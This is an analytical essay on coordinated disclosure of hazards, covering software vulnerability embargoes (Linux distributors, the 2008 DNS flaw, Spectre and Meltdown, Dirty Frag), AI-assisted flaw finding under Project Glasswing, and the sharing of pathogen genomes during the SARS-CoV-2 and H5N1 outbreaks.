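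Attack records give a more direct, though limited, check. If attackers were finding many more flaws before disclosure, attacks on a growing share of exploited flaws should begin on or before the day of publication. VulnCheck's counts for the first half of 2026 show no such growth, though they omit later attacks and any that nobody noticed. The duplicate reports are good evidence that honest researchers now find the same flaws more often, but they don't yet show how much more often attackers do. A finder who plans to delay disclosure should still assume that attackers using the same tools can find the flaw too.

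## Telling selected defenders first

If a flaw affects only one company's product, the finder can report it to that company and wait for a fix. But many products may share a flaw because they use the same component, chip or technical standard. If one maker patches early, attackers can learn about the flaw from its patch and attack the other makers' customers. An embargo lets all the makers prepare patches in secret and release them together, but each company told about the flaw could leak it.

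### How an embargo works

Linux, a free operating system, has unusually open rules for embargoes. One community writes its kernel, the core of the system, and distributors such as Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu package it with other software. The distributors get early notice of flaws through a private mailing list. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also have teams on the list, according to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. A distributor that only rebuilds another member's product has to show that early notice would let it release fixes sooner.

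Someone who finds a kernel flaw must tell the kernel's security team first, wait for a fix, and only then write to the distributors. *[RFC PATCH] Documentation*, a proposed addition to the kernel's documentation, explains that the kernel team's embargo starts when a fix is available, while the distributors' embargo generally starts with the first message. A finder who wrote to both at once could therefore use up the distributors' embargo before there was a fix to distribute. Openwall allows an embargo of at most 14 days and prefers fewer than seven. During that time the distributors adapt the fix to the older kernels they support, test it, and prepare an update and a public notice.

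An embargo ends early if someone publishes the details or attackers start using the flaw. Members often agree in advance to publish at once in either case, because continued secrecy would then mostly keep information from defenders.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names, such as the name of a bank's website, into numerical addresses. An attacker could use the flaw to plant a false address and send the bank's customers to a fake site. The flaw was in the design of DNS itself, so it affected products from many vendors.

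Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used DNS software, and they called a secret meeting at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March. Some engineers flew there without knowing what the bug was, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008). Sixteen vendors attended, according to a news article in a court exhibit on Justia. The group chose a stopgap that made false answers much harder to plant and disguised the exact nature of the flaw, and agreed to release it together on 8 July.

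CERT/CC then contacted about 150 vendors in two rounds (Faber 2008, *Responsible Disclosure*). The first message gave no details and only asked which vendors had written their own DNS software. The second gave the technical details and the timetable. This let CERT/CC find out who needed the details before sharing them.

The flaw stayed secret for the 99 days between the meeting and the patch. Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate about it for another 30 days, to give people time to install the patch, but the details came out sooner. Administrators complained that they couldn't judge whether the patch was worth the disruption, and Thomas Ptacek of the company Matasano publicly doubted that the flaw was serious. Kaminsky briefed Ptacek and another sceptic by phone, and both changed their minds. But on 21 July the researcher Halvar Flake published a guess about the flaw, and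 Matasano, which knew the details, confirmed it on its blog, as eWeek reported. The company soon removed the post, but copies had already spread. Exploit code appeared two days later, and Faber dates the first confirmed attacks to 30 July.

Faber's measurements suggest that the leak mattered, because nearly half of the home machines he tracked were still vulnerable at the time. About 70% were vulnerable at the start and 47% after the first weekend, with little improvement in the second week. Most patching was over within a month, although 20–25% of machines remained vulnerable. Faber concluded that the long private period had added minimal risk and that the planned 30-day delay would have been enough. He worked at CERT, which had helped run the embargo, but his dates and counts support both conclusions.

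They can't show whether criminals had heard of the flaw earlier. Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, thought it had "undoubtedly" leaked to them before the public leak, because too many people knew. In the underground chat channels Faber cites, people reacted to the news of 8 July with "haha nice", and links to the details appeared only after the public leak. This is weak evidence against Schneier, because a criminal with a valuable secret might not share it in a chat room. Dark Reading's *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* reports that another researcher, Pieter de Boer, found the flaw on his own only 51 hours after the announcement. So even if every insider had kept quiet, the details would probably not have stayed secret for the full 30 days. Before the announcement, outsiders had no particular reason to look for the flaw.

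### Spectre and Meltdown

Hardware flaws need longer embargoes. In June 2017 Google's Project Zero told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown, which let one program read data that the processor should have kept from it. Because nobody could replace all the affected chips, operating-system makers had to change how their software used the processor, chip companies had to write new microcode (low-level instructions inside the chip), and cloud companies had to update huge numbers of servers. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018.

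Linux developers prepared part of the defence in public code and described it as general hardening. Outsiders noticed the developers hurrying through a large change that slowed computers down, and in late December a public message from an AMD engineer gave a clue to the reason. The press reported a serious processor flaw on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days early. By then several other research groups had independently found the flaws. The embargo had still held for seven months, and most large companies had fixes ready or nearly ready. Despite the long preparation, Intel later asked customers to stop installing some microcode updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

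The Linux distributors' shared mailing list limits embargoes to 14 days, so a seven-month embargo would break its rules. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023) accepted that 14 days might be too short for many of the processor flaws that companies had handled since mid-2017, and he was glad that finders had brought almost none of them to the list. The limit therefore keeps some of the most serious flaws off the list.

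### Dirty Frag

The Dirty Frag embargo, one of the earlier examples of rediscovery, broke within hours of the details reaching the Linux distributors. Hyunwoo Kim had reported the flaw privately to Linux maintainers on 30 April, according to The Record. Linux developers often fix such flaws in public code without mentioning security, so the secret Kim and the maintainers were keeping was that the change fixed a dangerous flaw. According to his timeline in *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, he sent the details to the distributors on 7 May, and they agreed that he would publish if a third party released an exploit first. Someone did so the same day, and Kim published at the maintainers' request before any distributor had a patch ready.

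The Decoder described this as independent discovery, but a developer who gave the name Trevor told iTnews, in *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, that he had found the flaw by reading the public code change, without AI and without knowing of the embargo. This method required no leak from an insider. Another researcher did find part of the flaw independently and reported it to the maintainers nine hours after Kim did.

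The early release may not have done much damage. Microsoft saw limited attacks that could have involved either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, a similar flaw from the week before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*.

Even before this, the engineer Jeremy Stanley had written that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and stop embargoing it. Coopersmith (2026) listed the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three DNS servers among those who seemed to agree. The developer Greg Dahlman replied that AI had made flaws much easier to find without making patches equally easy to write, and that dropping embargoes wouldn't change this.

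Dahlman is right that someone still has to write and test the patches. But the Dirty Frag embargo was weak because the Linux fix was public while the distributors were still preparing, which has little to do with AI. The DNS vendors, by contrast, kept their fix private until release day and chose one that disguised the flaw. An embargo of a few days can still be useful if the fix stays private too.

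### The cost of each added insider

An extra insider can protect more users on release day, but is also one more possible source of a leak. Suppose a vendor that serves a share $s$ of all users would need $d$ days to prepare its fix if it first heard of the flaw on publication day. Telling it early spares those users $d$ days of exposure. It also adds a chance $q$ of a leak that exposes every user for the $D$ days until the other fixes are ready. If a day of exposure is equally harmful in both cases, telling the vendor reduces expected harm when

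$$sd>qD.$$

With made-up values of $q=0.2\%$, $D=30$ and $d=20$, a vendor is worth telling if it serves more than 0.3% of users. Microsoft easily meets that threshold, but a small vendor that serves 0.01% of users does not. A thousand such vendors would together serve a tenth of all users, but telling all of them would make a leak about 86% likely.

The calculation also explains why coordinators tell people in stages. Three days before the fixes are released, $D$ is 3 and the threshold falls to 0.03%. A coordinator can therefore start with the few experts needed to design a fix, add the large vendors next, and warn smaller ones shortly before release.

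Some insiders are riskier than others. Microsoft expelled a Chinese security company from its early-notice programme in 2012 for leaking details of a flaw, while Matasano seems to have published by accident. It can also be hard to tell whether anyone leaked. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, cite attempts to exploit flaws in the programming language PHP before the flaws were disclosed in October 2026. Attackers might have heard of those flaws from an insider or found them independently.

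### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to a tool for finding flaws, instead of early notice of a single flaw. Participants in its Project Glasswing could use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. The twelve launch partners, all based in the US, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, and IBM joined in May. Anthropic's terms excluded companies controlled from China or Russia, and independent researchers didn't get access. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations.

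Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used this difference in access to estimate what the model did for defenders. His main comparison covers 13 Glasswing firms and 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. He estimated

$$\log(1+N_{it})=\alpha_i+\delta_t+\beta\,(\text{Glasswing}_i\times\text{Post}_t)+\varepsilon_{it},$$

where $N_{it}$ is the number of flaws in firm $i$'s products that became public in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ allows for lasting differences between firms, and $\delta_t$ for changes that affect all firms in the same month. $\text{Glasswing}_i\times\text{Post}_t$ is 1 for a participating firm from the month it gained access. $\beta$ therefore measures how much more disclosures grew at the Glasswing firms than at the Chinese ones. Mosk's estimate was 0.784, an increase of about 120%, or some 36 extra flaws per firm each month.

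| Outcome | Change at Glasswing firms | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All disclosed flaws | Up about 120% | Chinese firms |
| All disclosed flaws, up to May 2026 | Up about 40% | 26 large firms outside China |
| High-impact flaws | Up about 150% | Chinese firms |
| Vendors' time to fix reported flaws | No detectable slowdown | Other vendors outside China |
| Share exploited within a month | Down 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% | Chinese firms |
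| Number exploited within three months | No detectable change | 26 large firms outside China |

The Glasswing firms seem to have found more flaws themselves, with the average rising from about 4 a month per firm to 32. Repeating the analysis with a false launch date one year earlier showed no effect, which makes it less likely that the two groups were already diverging before the launch.

The share of exploited flaws could have fallen simply because the firms disclosed more flaws. Suppose attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws. If the firms then find and disclose 1,400 more that no attacker was using, the share falls from 1.4% to about 0.6%, although attackers still exploit the same 14. Mosk gives this explanation and calls the decline suggestive. His counts rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall. So the extra disclosures don't appear to have caused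 a wave of attacks, but he hasn't shown that they prevented any. A benefit may take longer to appear, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in those months.

After the launch, outside researchers shifted some of their work from Glasswing firms' code to other vendors' code. Mosk followed 7,237 of them and estimated that someone who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. They were no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether. Some of the decline may continue an earlier trend, and it is small in absolute terms, at about one fewer flaw per researcher every two years among those who had mostly studied Glasswing code.

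The study has other important limits. Anthropic did not choose its partners at random, and many of them are among the largest software makers in the world. The Chinese firms are much smaller, and when Mosk limited that group to 27 named technology firms, such as Huawei and Lenovo, the estimated increase in disclosures fell to about 90%. Chinese firms also disclose under different rules, although Mosk found no sign that those rules or their enforcement changed around the launch. The comparison with large firms outside China avoids this problem, but it ends in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June. Its smaller estimate may reflect the short period as well as the different firms.

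Mosk also couldn't tell whether users installed the fixes, and he could measure repair times only for flaws that vendors had already fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, so vendors may have had a large backlog that he couldn't measure. The partners' head start also shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

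### A private warning in biology

In October 2025 Microsoft researchers published a paper in *Science* showing that AI-designed sequences could get past some of the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. They handled the finding much as security researchers handle a serious software flaw. They first warned screening providers and government officials in confidence, then worked with the providers on updates and tested the results. They published only after improved software was in use, about two years after the project began, and restricted access to the most sensitive material.

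This case suited an embargo because there were few screening providers, the researchers could identify them, and the providers could improve their software without waiting for millions of customers to act. The embargo gave the providers time to make those improvements, but the updated software still missed some sequences, and it can't help when a manufacturer doesn't screen its orders. This success alone is weak evidence that an embargo would help with research for which no defence exists.

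### Early reports to governments

Some laws also require vendors to tell the government early. Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days, as Mosk explains. The rules also forbid researchers from publishing details before a fix is available or from sharing them with foreign organisations other than the vendor. This makes it hard for Chinese researchers to involve a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC.

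The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a narrower duty, in force since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Governments can use them to warn hospitals or power companies, and to notice when attacks in several countries involve the same flaw.

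While lawmakers were debating the Act in 2023, dozens of security specialists objected in an open letter that such reports would give many government agencies a running list of unfixed flaws. They feared that spies or criminals might steal the list, and that a government might use it for its own spying. Both fears are reasonable. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had read private flaw reports in its bug tracker and used at least one to attack Firefox users. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that China's reporting rule had probably contributed to the increased use of zero-days by Chinese state groups, although it couldn't show that any particular exploit came from a mandatory report.

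The objection is much stronger against the Chinese rule, which covers flaws that attackers may not yet know about, so a stolen report could create a new threat. The European duty covers flaws that at least one attacker already uses, and the early warning needs little technical detail. A leak could still spread such a flaw from one spy agency to many criminals, so governments should collect only the detail they need and limit who can read it. The same concern applies to private companies, since a backlog of thousands of serious flaws found with Mythos Preview would also be worth stealing.

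### Those left out

The Spectre and Meltdown embargo showed how uneven early notice can be. Large cloud companies had months to prepare, while several smaller competitors and the developers of OpenBSD learned of the flaws from the news. Intel also didn't warn the US government's computer emergency team in advance, and later told Congress this was because it had seen no sign of attacks. That reason is hard to accept, since the team could have used the notice to prepare advice for everyone outside the embargo.

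An embargo can still help companies that are left out of it. A small company that only has to install someone else's patch benefits if the patch is ready when the flaw becomes public. But a company that has to write its own patch starts work when attackers do, and it may lose customers to a larger competitor that had advance notice.

The kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman takes a stricter view of equal treatment. *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions* quotes him as saying that the kernel team is not allowed to notify anyone early, because it would then have to tell everyone about everything. This rule prevents favouritism, but it leaves whoever finds a vulnerability to decide whether the distributors get any warning.

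Aspen Digital published a proposal for public rules on early access to AI models that are good at finding software flaws. It argues that a developer choosing partners privately will overlook some critical systems, because no single company knows all the software that energy, communications and finance depend on. It also argues that selective access can give some firms a commercial advantage. The rules would cover who is eligible, what participants must do, how access expands, who coordinates it and who sets the rules. The proposal's authors work for Comcast, a communications company that might want such access itself, but the argument doesn't depend on their employer.

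Publishing the criteria wouldn't get small vendors included, because each would still protect too few users to pass the test in the earlier calculation. Coordinators can reduce the disadvantage by telling small vendors in the last few days before disclosure and by preparing patches that outsiders can use immediately. Mosk's results suggest that vendors outside Glasswing also gained something, since researchers who moved away from the partners' code reported more flaws to them. But those vendors didn't have the model to help them fix the flaws.

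## How open pathogen genomes become tests, vaccines and surveillance

Someone who arranges an embargo has to know which defenders to tell. At the start of an epidemic, nobody knows who will develop the tests and vaccines. The first widely used test may come from a hospital in Berlin, and one of the first vaccines from a company that has never sold a vaccine. Biologists can avoid guessing who needs a new virus's genome by posting it where anyone can use it.

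### What a genome makes possible

PCR, the standard laboratory test for a virus, copies a short stretch of the virus's genome from a patient's swab until there is enough for a machine to detect. Test designers need a stretch that every sample of the new virus contains and other viruses lack. They can find one by comparing genomes on a computer, then check the test with a harmless synthetic fragment.

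A genome also contains the instructions for making each of the virus's proteins. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine uses a molecule called messenger RNA to carry the instructions for the spike, a protein on the surface of the coronavirus. The recipient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Moderna could therefore make the vaccine from the sequence, without having the virus. Older kinds of vaccine need more than the sequence. Two of China's first Covid-19 vaccines, for example, used killed virus, which the makers first had to grow.

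Scientists can draw a virus's family tree by comparing many of its genomes. A virus makes occasional copying errors, which its descendants inherit, so two patients whose viruses share several unusual errors probably belong to the same chain of infection. Errors also build up at a fairly steady rate, about two a month for SARS-CoV-2 early in the pandemic. If two samples taken on the same day differ by four errors, each line has probably gained two, and their common ancestor existed about a month earlier. A branch that grows much faster than its neighbours may be a new variant that spreads more easily. Scientists can draw the branches from genomes alone, but without sampling dates they find it hard to tell when the branches split, and without locations they can't see where the virus travelled.

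### The first SARS-CoV-2 genome

Chinese scientists had sequenced most of the SARS-CoV-2 genome about two weeks before it appeared on a public website. The table shows the number of days before or after that posting.

| Date | Event | Days from posting |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | Vision Medicals, a commercial laboratory, has most of the genome | −15 |
| 28 December | Lili Ren, a virologist in Beijing, submits a sequence to GenBank | −14 |
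| 2 January 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology has at least a near-complete draft | −9 |
| 3 January | China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) has a complete genome | −8 |
| 5 January | Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai has a genome and submits it to GenBank | −6 |
| 11 January | Edward Holmes posts Zhang's genome on the forum virological.org | 0 |
| 13 January | The Charité hospital in Berlin sends the World Health Organization (WHO) a test protocol, and Moderna settles its vaccine design | +2 |
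| 7 February | Moderna finishes its first batch for human trials | +27 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | +65 |

Ren's submission became known only in January 2024, when a committee of the US Congress released a letter about it. Dillinger reports in *Genetic sequence of coronavirus was submitted to US database* that the sequence was nearly identical to the one GenBank published on 12 January 2020. But the submission lacked information that GenBank requires. Staff asked Ren for it on 31 December and got no reply, and it isn't clear why. GenBank dropped the file from its queue on 16 January. The health department said in a letter quoted by The San Juan Daily Star that staff had given the file a "technical, but not scientific or public health" review.

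Accounts differ on when the Wuhan institute sequenced the virus. Associated Press' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) reports that Shi Zhengli's team there had fully decoded it by 2 January. In *How Virologists in China Worked to Warn the World About COVID-19*, Shi told Quammen that this version was a provisional draft and that she had a confirmed genome on 6 January. The China CDC's date comes from *A Novel Coronavirus Genome Identified in a Cluster of Pneumonia Cases* (2020), by its own scientists Tan, Zhao and colleagues.

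The date of the first release is also in dispute, partly because of time zones. The forum post, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome*, is headed 10 January but appeared on the morning of 11 January, Shanghai time. GISAID says in *Data availability, 21 March 2023* (2023) that the China CDC was first, sharing genomes through GISAID shortly after midnight on 10 January, Universal Time. Critics told Quartz that those genomes appeared only on 12 January. The Charité team's paper, written within two weeks of these events, also gives 12 January for the GISAID genomes. Both sides could be right if the China CDC submitted its files on the 10th and outsiders first saw them on the 12th. The dispute matters more for scientific credit than for the response, since Zhang's genome was public by the 11th.

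### Why the laboratories waited

On 3 January China's National Health Commission ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the outbreak without permission. Officials later said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and to have several laboratories confirm the result. Shi similarly told Quammen that she had been cautious because the first published SARS genome, from 2003, had contained mistakes. But the Associated Press, in its investigation, blames tight control of information and competition within the Chinese health system.

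The fear of mistakes was reasonable, but it didn't require secrecy. Holmes and Zhang posted a genome, invited everyone to use it, and later replaced it with an updated version. A laboratory could also have published an early draft and labelled it preliminary. Preventing a virus from escaping a laboratory depends on how staff handle the samples, so a ban on publishing its genome sequence doesn't help.

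Zhang had reason to hesitate before releasing the genome. He warned health officials about the virus on 5 January, and China's top health official ordered his laboratory closed a day later, according to the Associated Press's *How the search for the origins of COVID-19 turned politically poisonous* (2024). On 11 January, Zhang was on a plane about to leave Shanghai when Holmes, a colleague at the University of Sydney, called to ask permission to release the genome. Zhang told TIME that he asked for one minute to think and then agreed. Three Chinese government institutions published their own sequences the next day.

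### From sequence to test and vaccine

The Charité team was quick partly because it had started before the genome came out. Corman, Landt and colleagues (2020) write in *Detection of 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) by real-time RT-PCR* that they had seen social media reports of a SARS-like virus. They took 729 sequences of SARS-related viruses from GenBank, removed duplicates and artificial sequences, and drafted tests from the remaining 375. When Holmes posted the new genome, they picked the three drafts that matched it best. Two days later they sent the WHO a protocol with results from 75 patient samples, and they soon extended the trial to 297 samples containing other respiratory viruses, without a false positive. They did this without having the new virus or a sample from anyone infected with it.

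Ben Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, said that many other laboratories also had working tests within days (McGregor, 2020, *How an overlooked scientific feat led to the rapid development of COVID-19*). The Lausanne hospital where Pillonel, Scherz and colleagues worked used the Charité test for the first months of the pandemic. They credit openly published methods with building testing capacity worldwide (2020, *Letter to the editor*).

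A published test design still needs local work to produce a reliable test. *Rapid establishment of laboratory diagnostics for the novel coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 in Bavaria* (Konrad, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) reports that the same design performed differently on different laboratory systems. The United States had the genome as early as Germany did, but its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty kits in February 2020, and American testing fell weeks behind.

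Moderna counted 63 days from settling its vaccine design to the first injection. It spent 25 of them making the first batch and 17 testing it before shipping it to the National Institutes of Health, which ran the trial. The design took only two days because much of the science already existed. *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Stenseth, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2021) says the rapid development was possible only because of earlier research on other coronaviruses, such as the one that causes MERS. So both the test and the vaccine depended on years of published work as well as on the new genome.

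### What the delay cost

The length of the delay depends on the date one counts from. If Ren's sequence had gone online when she submitted it, the world would have had it 14 days earlier. But Wuhan had not yet announced an outbreak, and the biologist Kristian Andersen told Dillinger that nobody reviewing the file could have connected it with one. Outsiders would probably have noticed the sequence only after the announcement on 31 December, so the delay that mattered was about 11 days. Counting from Zhang's submission, the delay was six days.

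The outbreak grew between 100 and 200 times from 2 to 30 January, according to the Associated Press, which used figures that the China CDC compiled afterwards. If the growth was steady, the number of cases over six days multiplied by between

$$100^{6/28}\approx 2.7 \quad\text{and}\quad 200^{6/28}\approx 3.1.$$

The outbreak therefore roughly tripled during the shortest of these delays, but the delay didn't cause all of that growth. Chinese laboratories already had the sequence and could make tests from it. The authorities also didn't announce until 20 January that the virus spread between people, and that delay probably mattered more for people in China.

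The effect on tests in other countries is easier to estimate. If Zhang's genome had appeared on 5 January and the Charité team had worked at the same pace, the WHO would have had the protocol around 7 January. That would have helped scientists in Thailand, who found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Nobody can say how many infections six more days of testing would have prevented worldwide. Many governments did little for weeks after they had the genome and a test.

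The benefit of earlier release is harder to estimate for vaccines. The virologist Jesse Bloom argued that releasing Ren's sequence immediately could have sped up vaccine development by several weeks, and that the vaccines saved thousands of lives a week in the United States alone. "Several weeks" seems too long, since the sequence was submitted only two weeks before the posting. If the vaccines saved 5,000 American lives a week, for example, giving every dose six days earlier would have saved about 4,300 more lives, and giving every dose 14 days earlier would have saved 10,000 more.

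Those figures hold only if starting a day earlier would have meant finishing a day earlier. Moderna's vaccine received US authorisation on 18 December 2020, 342 days after the posting, and trials and manufacturing took up most of that time. A large vaccine trial can produce results only after enough volunteers have caught the disease, so starting earlier, at a time when fewer people are catching it, may bring the results forward by less than the head start. The delay probably did lead to deaths by making vaccines available later, but the number depends on how the trials would have gone with an earlier start, which can't be known.

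### Cattle flu data without dates or places

The US Department of Agriculture confirmed on 25 March 2024 that H5N1 bird flu had infected dairy cattle. On 21 April, 27 days later, it posted genetic data from 239 samples taken from cattle, birds and other animals. The files contained unassembled fragments and gave the country and year of each sample, but not the exact date or state. The department said it was posting raw data to avoid a longer wait and would later publish finished genomes with more detail.

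Outside scientists assembled the fragments within days. The virus's family tree suggested that it had passed from birds to cattle once, probably months before anyone noticed, and had then spread among the herds. But the scientists couldn't tell from the files which state had infected which, or whether the samples came from early or late in the outbreak. In May 2024 Nguyen, Hutter and colleagues, a team that included government scientists with access to the missing details, posted *Emergence and interstate spread of highly pathogenic avian influenza A(H5N1) in dairy cattle*. They also found a single jump from birds, and concluded that moving cattle that had no symptoms had probably helped spread the virus.

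It's hard to show that the missing labels made the outbreak worse. The department had the full data, and on 24 April it ordered farmers to test milking cows before moving them to another state. But nobody outside the department could check whether the order fitted the evidence or came too late. The department could have added the month and state to each file without naming a farm, and outsiders could then have answered much of their question.

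### Measuring the value of speed

*Global disparities in SARS-CoV-2 genomic surveillance* (Brito et al., 2022) used genomes from 189 countries to estimate how quickly a country would detect a new variant. It suggests a benchmark of sequencing about 0.5% of cases and sharing the results within 21 days. In the first two years of the pandemic, laboratories in high-income countries submitted about a quarter of their genomes within that time, compared with 5% in low- and middle-income countries. A laboratory that sequences thousands of samples but posts them two months later can give less warning than one that posts a few hundred promptly.

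The benchmark measures only detection. To estimate lives saved, researchers would need a comparable epidemic in which laboratories kept the genomes secret, and they would still have to separate the effect of open data from that of the tests, vaccines and restrictions that followed. The dated steps that came after the first SARS-CoV-2 genome are better evidence that openness speeds up defences than any estimate of its total benefit.

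Surveillance has continued on a smaller scale since the emergency ended, and scientists still make discoveries with it. In early 2025, for example, virus genomes from cattle in Nevada belonged to a different branch of H5N1 from the one in other states, which meant that birds had infected cattle a second time. A test that only detects H5N1 could not have shown this.

Access to SARS-CoV-2 data has become less certain. Nextstrain, an open project that turns genomes into family trees, had more than 36,000 visitors to its GISAID-based dashboard between March and September 2025 (Nextstrain, 2025). GISAID has since ended data feeds to several groups that track variants. GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) accuses one scientist of letting people use the data without accepting its terms, and accuses a dashboard's developers of not using their feed as promised.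 Nextstrain's *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026) accuses GISAID of rewriting history, and members of three other variant-tracking projects also dispute GISAID's account.

Whoever is right about the terms, these groups had been analyzing genomes for people who would never download one themselves. Nextstrain can still draw trees from GenBank, but many laboratories post only to GISAID, so a health official who relied on one of the dashboards may see fewer samples even if laboratories are sequencing as many as before.

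### Why a virus differs from a software flaw

In the earlier worked example, publishing a software flaw that nobody could fix only helped attackers. In an epidemic, most of the harm comes from the virus itself, which spreads whether or not anyone has read its genome. Keeping the genome secret protects nobody from infection and delays the tests and vaccines that still have to be invented. A software vendor, by contrast, can usually write a patch after a private report.

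Someone might still use a genome to do deliberate harm. But while the virus is infecting large numbers of people, posting its genome adds little risk, because an attacker would cause little harm beyond what the virus is already causing.

This argument fails for a pathogen that no longer circulates. Smallpox has infected nobody since the 1970s, the known stocks are in two guarded laboratories, and most people born since then have no immunity. A genome could help an attacker obtain a virus like this that is no longer found in nature, as could the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists later reconstructed. Defenders also gain less from the genome, because there are no patients to test and no spread to trace. A sequence posted to help fight an outbreak remains available after the disease has gone.

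SARS shows that defenders may still need a pathogen's genome after the pathogen has been contained. The 2003 virus has caused no known human cases since 2004. In 2020, its sequence and those of its relatives in bats let the Charité team draft tests for SARS-CoV-2 before anyone had published the new virus's genome, and laboratories could check those tests with SARS material instead of handling the new virus. The case for publishing a contained pathogen's genome is therefore stronger when a close relative is likely to appear, and weaker when the pathogen has no such relatives and people have lost their immunity to it.

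## Why those who hold hazard information share it or keep it back

Posting a genome or reporting a software flaw mostly benefits people other than the discloser, who may be worse off for it. Chinese officials ordered Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory to close in January 2020, soon after he had warned them about SARS-CoV-2. *Data, disease and diplomacy*, a study of GISAID, describes why governments may not want data on lethal viruses shared. Other countries may blame them for an outbreak and stop trading with them, and companies may use the data to make medicines that those governments can't afford. Scientists worry that rivals will publish first. A security researcher may face legal threats, and a pilot who admits a mistake may lose a licence.

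A holder who considers only its own interests will disclose when

$$B+kR>qL.$$

Here $B$ is what the holder gains directly from others knowing, $R$ is a promised reward and $k$ is the chance of receiving it. $L$ is the loss that disclosure might bring, and $q$ is the chance of suffering it. Suppose a country that reports a new virus gains foreign help worth 50 million dollars, but faces a 40% chance of travel bans that would cost it 500 million. On average it loses 150 million by reporting. A promised reward of 200 million won't change its decision if it thinks it has only a 50% chance of being paid. If other governments also halve the chance of a ban, the same promise is enough to make reporting worthwhile.

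### Indonesia's H5N1 samples

For about fifty years, countries sent influenza viruses to laboratories working with the WHO and asked for nothing in return. Indonesia did the same after it found its first human cases of H5N1 bird flu in July 2005. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) summarises a paper in which the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, and three colleagues explained why the country stopped sending them.

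Indonesia's first complaint was about credit. From April 2006, foreign scientists presented analyses of Indonesian viruses at meetings without asking or telling Indonesia. Others offered Indonesians co-authorship only when a paper was nearly finished. WHO guidance of March 2005 had said that laboratories in its network would seek permission before publishing or passing viruses to anyone outside the network. In late 2006, Indonesian officials learned that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from one of their viruses. They expected that Indonesia, which had given the virus away, would be unable to afford the vaccine.

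According to the officials, Indonesia stopped sending samples in January 2007. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, dates the decision to late 2006. Indonesia was more open with virus sequences. In 2006 it had asked for its sequences to go into GenBank, and Supari said in an interview republished by BioEd Online that it shared sequences with GISAID, which she trusted because it had a transfer agreement. Vaccine makers then normally worked from virus samples, so withholding samples gave Indonesia more leverage than withholding sequences. Now that a company can start from a sequence, as Moderna did, countries have more reason to bargain over sequences too.

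No treaty clearly obliged Indonesia to share its H5N1 samples. It claimed sovereign control over them, citing the Convention on Biological Diversity, which lets governments set conditions on access to their genetic resources. Fidler thought the convention was a poor fit for H5N1, because it protects resources that countries want to conserve and everyone wanted to get rid of the virus. New international health rules took effect in June 2007 and required countries to report "public health information". The United States argued that this included samples, and Indonesia disagreed.

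Withholding the samples put other countries at risk, because scientists needed the samples to track the virus and update tests. It also worked as a negotiating tactic. People had known for years that poor countries would get little pandemic vaccine, but the World Health Assembly, where WHO member states vote, took up the issue seriously only after Indonesia's refusal. In May 2007 it asked for a vaccine stockpile and fairer terms for sharing viruses. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, but the underlying dispute continued.

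### What the 2011 framework promises

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under it, countries share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that use the laboratory network make yearly cash payments. Companies that receive the viruses also sign contracts. Under the standard terms in WHO's *SMTA 2*, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list. One option is to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line.

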